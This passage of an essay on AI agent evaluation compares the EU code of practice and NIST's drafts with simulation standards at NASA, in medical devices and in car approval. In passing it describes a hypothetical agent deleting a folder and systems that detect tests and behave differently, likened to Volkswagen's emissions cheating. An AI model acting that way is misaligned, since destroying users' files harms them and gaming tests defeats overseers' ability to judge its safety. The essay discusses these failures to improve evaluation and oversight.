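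The AI Office also receives at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to see whether the tasks look realistic, but they would almost never include the one task in 12,300 on which the invented agent deleted a folder. The code partly fills this gap by requiring companies to hand over any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for more random samples.

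Outside evaluators have to test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, so Accenture would have to show that it doesn't depend on its joint business with Anthropic.

### What NIST recommends

The United States has no equivalent federal obligation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the center has since become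 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Following some of the recommendations in DCOD's draft *Agents IA* (2026) would settle questions about the invented report. The draft recommends that evaluators record settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and fix an agent's budget in advance, for example at 500,000 weighted tokens. It also recommends that they put "canary strings", which are unique sequences of characters, in their test files. If a model can complete a canary string, it has probably seen the test during training.

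But the draft is mainly about what models *can* do. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to widen it, arguing that accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable a system is. An agent that handles 99.9% of tasks correctly would score very well on a benchmark but might still delete a customer's files once in every thousand tasks.

A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics and distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. ExecutiveGov notes that the two need different calculations. Suppose a model always gets the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions right and the other 20 wrong. Asking each question a thousand times establishes the 80% score on those questions almost exactly, but the margin of error for similar questions the benchmark might have contained is still about 8 percentage points either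 way. The company with a million runs confused the same two things. NIST recommends a family of statistical models that estimate how much questions vary in difficulty, and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

Government institutes from several countries have also agreed on common practices for automated evaluations. Their network, NAAIMES (2026), excludes both agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its guidance, though it says many of the practices also apply to agents. These exclusions are reasonable for a first document, but they leave the least official guidance for long agent runs, whose results are the most expensive to check.

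### Cost, secrecy and form-filling

Most of these items take little time to report, because the company already knows how many tasks it used, which version it tested and how many runs it threw away. Developers can object that competitors are releasing new models every few weeks, but that is a weak reason to leave these items out. Reading the 300 crashed tasks would take 50 hours at ten minutes each, which is very little beside a million runs.

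Outside testing is expensive. The EU code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, and a month's delay could cost a leading company a great deal of revenue. The code limits the burden by exempting models that are no riskier than one already assessed, and by allowing small companies to write shorter reports. A month's delay still seems reasonable for a model that could do serious damage, but it would be excessive for a minor update to a chatbot.

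A stronger objection is that some details should stay secret. Publishing test tasks makes them useless, because later models will learn the answers in training. Publishing a successful attack helps attackers, and transcripts of real conversations contain private information. Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers should withhold an assumption if revealing it would alert malicious people to a new threat.

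Very little of an honest report is sensitive, though. An attacker gains little from learning that a test had 12,300 independent tasks or that its grader missed a fifth of the failures. The EU code handles the sensitive parts by giving the AI Office the full report, apart from anything that national security law protects, and giving the public a summary from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information. The drawback is that the public has to trust the AI Office to read what it receives, and a broad reading of "commercial information" could leave the summaries nearly empty.

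The last objection is that developers will learn to fill in the form. Engineers call this "paper safety", meaning documents that only confirm a decision already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that current safety cases for AI risk becoming this. In their view, developers test a finished model, find no serious problem and argue that it is safe to release. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design and because the finished engines passed a test.

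They propose building the argument from the start of development and maintaining it until the system is retired, so that the evidence can still change the design. This would help, but a company could treat it as form-filling for years. Asking for entries that could embarrass the company is a better protection. For example, a company could write "We considered external validity" about any test, but an auditor can check a figure such as "The grader missed 40 of 200 planted failures", and a careless company won't have one.

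### Fields that already rely on simulation

Engineers in other industries have long had to decide how far to trust simulations, sometimes after a disaster. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests behind the program. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. In response to the investigation, NASA developed a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, which it first published in 2008.

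Under the standard, users rate a simulation on several factors, including how well it matches measurements, where its inputs came from and how sensitive its results are to changes. Anyone presenting a result to a decision-maker must also state its uncertainty and warn of any use of the model outside its validated range. The engineers who used Crater needed above all to take that kind of warning seriously.

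In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for medical devices. Under it, a manufacturer first writes down the question it wants to answer and exactly how the simulation will help answer it. One worked example uses a computer model of how much a pump damages red blood cells. The model needs less evidence if the pump supports a patient for a few hours of surgery than if a similar pump will keep someone alive for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this approach in its 2023 guidance.

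UN Regulation No. 157, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rule on systems that keep a car in its lane, also allows manufacturers to use simulation when seeking approval, especially for situations that are difficult to create on a track. They must show that the simulation is valid for each such situation and that its results correlate with physical tests. UNECE's wider guidelines on automated driving combine simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring after the car is on sale, so manufacturers cannot rely on simulated miles alone.

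| | Is it binding? | When is more evidence needed? | What counts as validation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-7009 | When NASA makes it a requirement of a programme or contract | When a wrong decision would cost more, or depends more on the simulation | Agreement with measurements, ideally from the real system in real conditions |
| ASME V&V 40 and FDA guidance | No, though the FDA decides whether to approve the device | When an error could hurt patients more, or little other evidence exists | Agreement with laboratory, animal or patient data that are relevant to the intended use |
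| UNECE rules on driving | Regulation 157 is, in countries that apply it; the guidelines are not | When an error could injure people more severely, or the simulation has more influence on the safety decision | Agreement with track or road tests in the situations concerned |

All three fields require more evidence when a mistake would be worse and when the decision depends more on the simulation.

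### What carries over to language models

This way of grading evidence is easy to apply to AI agents. If the invented company wants to offer its agent to 50 firms that keep daily backups, with staff watching every session, a bound of 480 in a million is more than enough, because the simulated result has little influence on the decision and a mistake would lose an afternoon's work. If the company wants to let the agent manage hospital records with nobody watching, the same bound is far too weak, because the simulated result is then the main evidence for a decision that could kill someone.

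Evaluators can also write down the intended use before they start, and require anyone who applies a result outside the range it covers to say so. Applying results from a 40-action test to a product that takes 400 actions repeats the mistake made with Crater.

Validation carries over to AI safety evaluation only in part. AI developers can compare simulated rates of common misbehaviour with rates in a pilot or after release, but they will have no real measurements for an attack on a power grid. Lee and colleagues add that even in ordinary use there is often no agreed right answer to measure against, so evaluators argue instead that a new system is no worse than an existing one, which may never have been certified itself.

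Even where measurements exist, they support fewer conclusions about untested cases than they do in engineering. If a beam holds at 10 tonnes and at 20, an engineer has physical reasons to believe that it will hold at 15. Evaluators have much weaker grounds for such inferences about language models. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can make a very rare failure common, so an evaluator can't assume that a result holds for inputs that merely resemble the test inputs. The FDA's guidance reflects a related difference, since it covers models built on physical or biological mechanisms but excludes those that machine learning produces from data.

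Engineering standards also assume that the tested system stays the same until somebody announces a change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on a model that belongs to another company, which may update it without notice. A firm that builds on such a model can't honestly put a version number in its report unless the supplier agrees to keep that version fixed.

Finally, these standards give little help with a system that behaves differently because it detects the test. In 2015, for example, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the difference by measuring emissions as the cars drove on ordinary roads, and the EU later added road tests to its approval process. The closest equivalent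 for AI agents is to monitor a sample of their real work after release and compare it with the developer's forecast.
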